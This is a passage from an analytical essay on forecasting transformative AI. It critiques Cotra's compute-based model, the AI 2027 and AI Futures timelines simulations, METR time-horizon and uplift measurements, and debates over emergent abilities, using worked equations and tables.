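With the limit in place, faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the date. Algorithms reach the limit in 2026 instead of 2040, but developers still can't afford the computation until 2044. Removing the limit while keeping the slow rate of progress brings the date forward by only two years. Someone who tested each input alone would therefore have concluded that neither mattered much, but changing both moves the date by 12 years. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, which is true only if the correction also raises the limit.

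Hadshar's comparison is an example of a sensitivity test. Hadshar replaced some of Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 46% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 32% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 20% | About 2090 |
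| Superforecasters, most conservative | 7% | After 2100 |

Spending made the biggest difference. Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to double about every 2.5 years after 2025, while the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling time of 8.4 years. The superforecasters also expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024, which was already too low by 2023. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question covered only image classification. Hadshar found that adjusting for this hardly changed the results, which makes sense given the limits on total progress.

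Cotra could have learned from a sensitivity analysis that the combination of the speed and limit of algorithmic progress deserved much more research than it got. Such an analysis can't show that algorithms will improve threefold each year, but it would also have shown how much the forecast depends on the amount of computation required, which Hadshar's test left unchanged. When Kokotajlo changed only the distribution for that amount, to one he considered reasonable, the median moved to about 2030.

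### Was the framework sound?

Alexander argues that Cotra got the hard parts right. In his view, AI did improve mainly through huge increases in computation, effective compute remained a useful measure of progress, and correcting one or two inputs would have produced a remarkably good forecast in 2020. In a comment on Cotra's announcement, Kokotajlo compared the framework to a climate model and other methods to extending a line through past temperatures. He argued that people who thought data mattered more than computation could still use the framework by changing the inputs.

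Critics reply that choosing a good structure is easier than estimating its inputs. When someone multiplies five guesses, each typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about five. If all five errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32. If one guess is baseless, the product is unreliable however good the other four are. Most of Cotra's smaller errors, like the large one, pushed the forecast toward later dates.

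A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a reason for that. Social pressure may have favored a respectable date around 2050, so a higher figure for algorithms would only have led Cotra to adjust something else. The commenter suspected ordinary motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom on algorithms, because there was essentially one relevant study and even rounding its result in the other direction would have given a date that was much too late. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so there had been room to adjust. Neither side can prove its case, but other people could find the error because Cotra published the inputs.

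Yudkowsky put a similar objection to Kokotajlo, who recalled adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet years earlier and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked, if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, why not admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters follow? Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role. The model is useful for finding which number two people disagree about. But Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about how much computation a transformative system would require, which, unlike spending or chip prices, nobody can measure until such a system exists.

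## Simulating AI that speeds up AI research

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published with the scenario in April 2025, started from what AI systems could already do, because nobody could measure how much computation a transformative system would need. It extended the trend in METR's time horizon until AI could outdo human programmers, and it included AI speeding up its own development along the way, which Cotra's model did not. Its developers have since rebuilt the model and revised their forecasts three more times, which gives an unusually full record of how a simulation's forecasts change with new evidence.

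### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has skilled people do a set of software and research tasks and records how long each one takes. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. They usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to each system's success rate. Suppose the curve for one system is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+t/60}$$

where t is the time a person needs, in minutes. The system succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% time horizon is only 15 minutes, and on four-hour tasks it succeeds one time in five. None of these figures describes how long the system itself works, which is often much less.

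Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Doubling every 210 days multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and doubling every 135 days multiplies it by 6.5.

The measure has known flaws. METR's human testers were not top experts and hadn't seen the tasks before. Specialists doing familiar work would be faster, which would make the horizons shorter. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo added that the people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that a system can get better at some tasks and still get a shorter horizon because of how the curve is fitted. He also worried that METR would have to stop by 2027, since longer tasks cost far more to build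 and to test on people. In November 2026, METR staff reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### A curve with a deadline

The simpler version of the *AI 2027* model began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which AI would count as a "superhuman coder," able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. Each gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

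That second curve has a surprising property. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

$$T + T(1-a) + \dots + T(1-a)^{n-1} = \frac{T}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^n\right]$$

As n grows, the term (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so even infinitely many doublings finish within T/a. With T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that is 45 months. Solving for the horizon H after t months, from a starting value H₀, gives

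$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{at}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-a)}$$

The exponent is about −6.6 for these values. The term in brackets reaches zero at 45 months, which makes the horizon infinite, and after that the formula produces complex numbers.

The next table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold, counting a month as 167 working hours. Starting from 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is about ten doublings away and Lifland's is about 16.

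| Each doubling is shorter by | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years | All doublings finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

With a constant doubling time, Lifland's stricter threshold adds more than two years to the forecast, but on the 10% curve it adds less than eight months. The starting point matters even less. If AI in 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need another 36 doublings, but on the 10% curve it would reach Lifland's threshold only eight months later. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with this starting value, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because many runs used the other curves.

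The simulation then shortened all these waits further by letting AI speed up research, so even the "exponential" runs bent upward.

### The dispute over the curve

titotal, the computational physicist who had criticized diamond nanomachines, worked through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal objected most strongly to the curve with the deadline, which the forecasters had done little to justify. They had argued, for example, that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks. The forecasters also cited faster progress since 2024, but many other curves also speed up.

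titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

The model also fixed a at 10% in every run. As the table shows, changing a from 5% to 15% moves Lifland's threshold by almost two years. The Monte Carlo results therefore left out one of the largest uncertainties, but their smooth spread of dates made the treatment of uncertainty look thorough.

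titotal found another problem by running the speed-up equation backward in time. It implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. In the version the authors preferred, the forecasters had typed in their own dates for a key milestone, although the write-up described fitting a curve to test scores. And the graph that the authors shared online to show their prediction didn't come from the model at all.

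Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They also accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a better model would include uncertainty about it, but they found titotal's alternative less plausible. A revised version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030, and still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Ruling out any built-in shortening of the doublings would still leave that chance above 10%.

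Their broader defense was that this was the "least bad" timelines model available. Data don't exist for every part of it, and a modeler who leaves out a factor for lack of data is in effect assuming it makes no difference. That is a good reason to build such a model. But the best available model of a poorly understood process can still be bad, so this defense is little help in judging how far to trust the model's dates.

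The blogger dynomight argued that this kind of mathematics may add little to a curve drawn by hand. If forecasters choose both the curve's shape and its numbers because the result looks right, the equation mostly reflects their opinion. But an equation is easier to check than a drawing. titotal found a 45-month deadline in the model and a contradiction with Jurkovic's estimate, neither of which could have been found in a line sketched on METR's graph. Kokotajlo also moved his own median from 2027 to 2028, partly because of the modeling.

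### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The modelers extend the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, then simulate how quickly a company reaches that amount as its computing power, staff and help from AI change.

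The second stage covers what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher, the level called "Superhuman AI Researcher" in the November forecast. Automated coding speeds this stage up, but only until the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The same series describes this stage. Let b be the length of each doubling of AI's boost to research, divided by the length of the one before. If b is below 1, the doublings get shorter and progress explodes. If the first doubling took four months and b were 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, all the doublings would be over in about 13 months. With b = 1.2, the new model's median, ten doublings would take almost nine years. Whether b is above or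 below 1 depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the new simulations, b was below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%. These values of b count only improvements in taste. In the full model, growing computing power also speeds up the third stage.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the difference of about five years to four changes.

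| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the model's parameters | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a separate input | About 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than predicted. Most of the rest was repair. The old model had assumed, without its authors noticing, that if AI doubled the speed of research for good, algorithms would improve twice as fast for good. Since the easy improvements come first, the gain should fade. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. (Compared with the old model's constant-doubling version, which gave September 2028, the delay is a little over three years.)

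Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the results by judgment. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo felt the milestone couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept its median and widened the range in both directions, giving a 9% chance to things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance to no AGI even by 2050.

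### New data and new yardsticks

By April 2026, new AI systems had kept up the fast trend of the previous two years, and the AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the automated coder forward by about six months. The evidence supports the change only loosely, since no measurement shows which horizon is enough.

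In August the group added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is the uplift now, D the time in which u − 1 doubles, and U the uplift that an automated coder would provide, the wait is

$$D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Raising the requirement, U, to 32 adds less than four months. The AI Futures Project gave this method the most weight, partly because its endpoint is clearer than those of methods based on time horizons or revenue.

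The estimate of present uplift is the weakest input. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April. Starting the simulation from 1.2 moves the forecast date to May 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

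All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate models, because the same people chose the inputs and the rest of the simulation was the same each time.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
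| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These dates are for the automated coder, and the August ones assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he considered an early date possible but not likely. In November he and his colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

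### Keeping the simulated paths that fit

The biggest reason for that change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

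That put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, although in August the group had judged overall progress to be 70–90% as fast as in the story. It was also far above what the simulations had predicted. Lifland and colleagues didn't have time to rebuild the model, so they kept its rules and input ranges and discarded the simulated paths that didn't match the 1.7.

A toy version illustrates this with 1,000 runs. In each run, the amount by which AI's speed-up exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals, and a superhuman researcher arrives when progress is five times as fast as normal.

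| Runs | Doubling time | Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Superhuman researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 12 months | 1.07 | 1.1 | March 2032 |
| 265 | 6 months | 1.15 | 1.3 | September 2028 |
| 15 | 3.3 months | 1.20 | 1.7 | July 2027 |
| 20 | 2 months | 1.09 | 1.7 | April 2027 |

Before filtering, the median is March 2032. Only 35 runs, or 3.5%, match a speed-up of 1.7 in November. Most of them come from the last row, so the median becomes April 2027. If the forecaster also knows that the speed-up in May was 1.2, only the 15 runs in the third row fit, and the median moves later, to July 2027. In the real model, also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May likewise gave a later date than the February 2027 median, because it ruled out the paths with the most sudden growth.

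Filtering is a sound way to correct a wrong guess about an input if the modelers' range included the right value. It also updates everything connected with that input. In the surviving paths of the real model, AI already had better research taste than the unfiltered model had assumed, typically equal to a median human researcher's. This is one reason the filtered date was earlier than a simple extrapolation would give.

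But the filter treats 1.7 as certain, even though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A more careful method keeps every run and weights it by how likely METR's estimate would be if that run were true. In the toy version, suppose METR would arrive at 1.7 half the time if the true speed-up were 1.7, 10% of the time if it were 1.3 and 1% of the time if it were 1.1. The four rows then have weights of 7, 26.5, 7.5 and 10, and the median is September 2028 instead of April 2027. The median is later because the slower paths were so much more common to begin with that even a modest chance of measurement error gives them substantial weight.

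Filtering also cannot add a mechanism that is missing from every run. The runs that pass the filter are those that reached 1.7 under the old rules, and if Anthropic reached it some other way, they may be a poor guide to what happens next. They also come from the extremes of the input ranges, where modelers usually have the least evidence.

The surprise should also have lowered confidence in the AI Futures Model. Suppose that in August a forecaster gave the model 80% weight and gave the other 20% to some unknown better model. The AI Futures Model put the chance of a speed-up that large at 4% at most, and suppose the better model would have put it at 20%. After the observation, the weights are 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so confidence in the AI Futures Model falls to at most 44%. The filtered date then deserves less than half the weight, and the unknown model has no forecast to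 supply the rest. Lifland and colleagues partly allowed for this by also using their simpler extrapolations.

### Doubts about the acceleration

Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for 1.7, because Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR had found most useful. The estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test results are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it contributed a factor of about 1.3, and only the second row of the toy version would still apply, with a date in September 2028.

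In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with other trend lines. The data also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone in its report, but if a jump was combined with a milder acceleration, less of the recent gain would repeat.

Tadepalli (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, two weeks after largely endorsing METR's findings. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. A model by Greenblatt implies that if this computing power grew at twice its usual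 rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Dividing the total speedup by 1.24 leaves a factor of 1.6 for everything else if METR's main estimate is right, and only 1.13 if the estimate of 1.4 is right. This objection is strong, but a company that buys more chips because AI has made its researchers more productive is still speeding up partly because of AI.

Tadepalli also doubted Anthropic employees' claims, made in informal polls, that AI had made their work up to 12 times as fast by October. Even a factor of seven would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the typical one would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculated that this corresponds to a labor speed-up of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of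 only 1.10 to 1.12. However, OpenAI asked researchers to compare the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older but already useful model, so their answers exclude GPT-5.2's own contribution. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on AI's performance on real work inside companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33, or about five doublings, amounts to a delay of about 20 months. The delay would be longer if the real-world horizon keeps growing more slowly, as it did at OpenAI between June and October. This casts serious doubt on using time horizons to predict when coding will be automated. It is weaker evidence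 against the November forecast, which relied mainly on how fast a company was improving its models.

Others thought that METR's findings justified a large change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. (Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report.) Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Tadepalli argued that the report had no bearing on whether progress will keep accelerating in this way, since someone who expects AI to stall for lack of data in other fields learns nothing from a faster pace inside an AI company.

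In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He suspected that many people were making up for having ignored earlier evidence and that some were now overreacting.

### Updating or fragility

Forecasts should change when new evidence arrives, so frequent revisions aren't necessarily a problem. They may be a problem if the forecaster could have predicted them, because someone who expects to have an earlier median in three months should have an earlier median now. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and expected to move that way once he knew more, but he left his median unchanged. The following April he moved it more than a year earlier. All three of his revisions in 2026 went in the same direction, which fits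 Mowshowitz's suspicion, though three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

The cause of each revision is more informative than its direction. The changes in April and August were mostly reasonable responses to faster progress and better ways of measuring it. In December 2025, when little had changed in the world, the forecast moved mainly because the model had been rebuilt. The rebuilt version gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old version's median date. The same group produced both versions eight months apart, so the range of dates in either one was too narrow to reflect what the group didn't know.

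The November observation was strong enough to move any sensible forecaster, but a model that covered the real possibilities would have given it more than a 4% chance. The new terms that pushed the date back in December may have made the surprise larger, because they reduced the help expected from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's findings suggest that the old model's more optimistic estimate of that help may have been closer to the truth, although it rested partly on a bug.

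Lifland twice adjusted the model's date by hand, moving it later to allow for unknown errors. Both times, the unadjusted date was closer to what he believed in November 2026. Unknown errors can make a forecast too early or too late, so they are a better reason to widen its range than to move the middle.

A median in 2027 can't move much earlier. If no superhuman researcher has arrived by the end of that year, the next large revision will have to be to a later date. Either outcome will be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If the AI Futures Project's "likely" means 60% and Mowshowitz's "under 50%" means 40%, the outcome will favor one forecast over the other by a factor of only 1.5.

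## Why unfamiliar capabilities defeat both methods

AI was already speeding up AI research when forecasters modeled that process, so they had some evidence to check their models against. They have much less evidence for an unfamiliar capability, meaning one with no past cases and no tested theory of its causes or effects. Forecasts of such capabilities fail in four main ways: no past case resembles the new one, a simulation leaves out the mechanism that matters, a measure stops tracking what it stands for, or the list of possible outcomes omits the one that occurs.

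### Past cases that don't fit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Their evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis. Most of these tools still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that sepsis predictors are the wrong comparison for language models. A hospital had to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to its systems and train its staff, so the hospital's caution determined how quickly the tool was adopted. A doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone, and one study found that 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions.

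The fifty cases resemble one another far more than any of them resembles ChatGPT, so they fail Yudkowsky's test of relevance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Their reference class was a poor guide to how fast people would try generative AI, but it may still be a good guide to how fast institutions will rely on it.

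### A missing mechanism

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb left out the reactions that supplied most of its energy. Economic models can have similar gaps. Erdil works through the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost. On the automated tasks, labor costs fall by 30%. Labor is about half of the total, so total costs fall by 15% and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%:

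$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.176 \approx 0.8\%$$

(The small difference from 0.7% comes from rounded inputs.) Every number describes what AI could do when Acemoglu made the estimate, and the formula has no term for tasks that AI learns to do later. Monte Carlo simulation wouldn't help, even with input ranges that seem cautious. If the share of tasks AI can do ranged from 15% to 25%, and the share of those worth automating from 15% to 35%, the results would run from 0.4% to 1.5%. If AI became able to do 60% of tasks and half of those were worth automating, the same formula would give 5.3%.

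Acemoglu's figure could still turn out to be right, since companies may adopt AI slowly. In that case two omissions would have canceled out.

### A measure that comes loose

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks. The standard measure of pretraining is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss is the average, over every word in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

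Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking this kind of progress is key to understanding advances in AI. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and anyone tracking only the loss would have missed it.

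Test scores can also diverge from what they are meant to measure. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written solutions that passed the automated checks of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified.

Time horizons can also misrepresent how fast AI is improving. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A forecaster who fitted a trend while horizons were between two and 30 minutes should have expected slower growth afterward.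 Horizons instead kept doubling at least as fast, so if Fithian is right, underlying progress accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the trend was fairly robust, with doubling times changing by less than 10%. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift any date that depends on reaching a fixed horizon by about five months.

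### An outcome nobody listed

Erdil reproduces a 2016 magazine table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng described what AI could do. The table doesn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Ng was describing the AI of the time rather than forecasting, but his table would have been a bad list of future possibilities.

Suppose a forecaster in 2016 listed four candidates for the public's main use of AI in 2026. To allow for a use not on the list, the forecaster reserves a probability r and multiplies each of the four listed probabilities by 1 − r.

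| Main use in 2026 | No reserve | 10% reserve | 30% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 40% | 36% | 28% |
| Self-driving cars | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| Sorting photos | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Translation | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Something else | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Logarithmic score if it is something else | Infinite | 2.30 | 1.20 |

Reserving some probability for unlisted uses is better than reserving none. A 10% reserve worsens the logarithmic score by only 0.11 if one of the four listed uses wins, and it prevents an infinitely bad score if chatbots win.

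The size of the reserve is much harder to justify, because an estimate based on earlier lists depends on how finely outcomes are described. The obvious method is to count how often those lists missed the outcome. If k of n lists missed it, the general form of Laplace's rule gives a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will. Suppose there are published lists for four earlier technologies. If the outcome is described finely ("students have chatbots write their essays"), all four lists missed it, and the rule gives 83%. If it is described broadly ("computers help people with paperwork"), none of them did, and the rule gives 17%. The history is the same in both cases and provides no basis for choosing between the descriptions.

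Waiting for results doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecast reserves 5% of its probability for unlisted outcomes and another reserves 30%. Each listed outcome that occurs favors the smaller reserve by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. Ten in a row would favor it by about 20 to one, and a single surprise would cancel about six of them. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only two transitions of their size so far, far fewer than ten.

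In the experiment on why a car won't start, people gave too little weight to "all other problems," so forecasters probably make their reserves too small. The experiment suggests the direction of this error but not its size. A reserve also doesn't describe the surprises it covers or separate good ones from bad ones, so nobody can estimate how much harm to expect from them.

### Abilities that appear with scale

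The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt gave a reason to expect such surprises regularly in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022). The argument starts from the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "More Is Different." A little uranium does nothing dramatic, but enough of it packed together starts a chain reaction. Steinhardt calls this emergence, a change in kind that results from a change in quantity, and gives four examples from AI:

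- Cheaper storage made it practical for machines to learn from data. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
- More computing power and data let neural networks overtake simpler methods, around 2015.
- By 2020, language models could do a new task after seeing a few examples of it, although nobody had trained them to do so. On one translation test, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 between versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters.
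- In 2021, researchers reported "grokking." Small networks got every training problem right after 1,000 steps of training but failed on new ones. After about 100,000 steps they suddenly began to solve new ones too.

Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. The gaps between them are shrinking, so anyone who extrapolates trends should expect them to break more and more often. Steinhardt therefore calls pure extrapolation "self-defeating."

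Four examples can't support much of a trend. Steinhardt calls the extrapolation "pretty sketchy" in *More is different in other domains* and turns to other sciences for a prior. Emergence is very common there, especially in biology, which Steinhardt considers most like machine learning. The examples also differ greatly in importance. The first two transformed the field, while grokking was a finding about small networks and artificial problems. Many comparable findings from the 1990s have probably been forgotten, which would make recent breaks look more frequent. The claim that scale can produce abilities nobody trained for doesn't depend on the gaps between breaks getting shorter.

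Steinhardt's remedy, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), is to use several comparisons to reason about future AI. Current AI is the natural starting point, but it lacks the abilities that will appear later. Humans have some of those abilities, but reasoning from human behavior can mislead. A third approach is to imagine what a perfect optimizer would do with a given goal. In another thought experiment, AI systems learn mostly while people are using them, instead of during training. Developers would then have less control over how the systems behave, and the change could be sudden, because learning during use is fast.

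*Anchor weights for ML* assigns a weight of 4 to current AI, 3 to complex systems such as economies and ecosystems, 2 to thought experiments, and a combined 1.7 to six other comparisons. Thought experiments therefore have about 19% of the total. Steinhardt finds them good for identifying large issues but poor on details. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas Steinhardt expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

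One reader asked for evidence that philosophical reasoning had made better predictions. Steinhardt said he hadn't claimed it was better, and suggested that a field which relied on it for about 5% of its thinking should move closer to half. This didn't answer the reader's question. A thought experiment can add an outcome to the list, which helps with the fourth failure, but it can't show how likely that outcome is.

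### Jumps in ability or in scoring

Researchers soon disagreed about whether the jumps were real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected tests, including arithmetic, on which models scored close to chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

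Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced many of these jumps. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of each digit | Chance of the whole answer |
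|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its progress looked smooth. They also produced artificial jumps in the measured performance of image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

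This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits. A forecaster may be able to predict a jump by tracking a smoother measure, provided they know how it converts into useful work.

That conversion is still the hard part. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published its loss data in November 2026, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In December, METR researchers were still proposing explanations for why OpenAI's loss data broke from its trend when two broad capability indexes didn't.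 They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Forecasters can therefore predict some smooth measures fairly well, but not which new abilities will come with them.

### Extrapolation or task difficulty

Erdil suggests using different methods for different tasks. Extrapolation often works best for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, Erdil would start from how hard they are and what resources they need.

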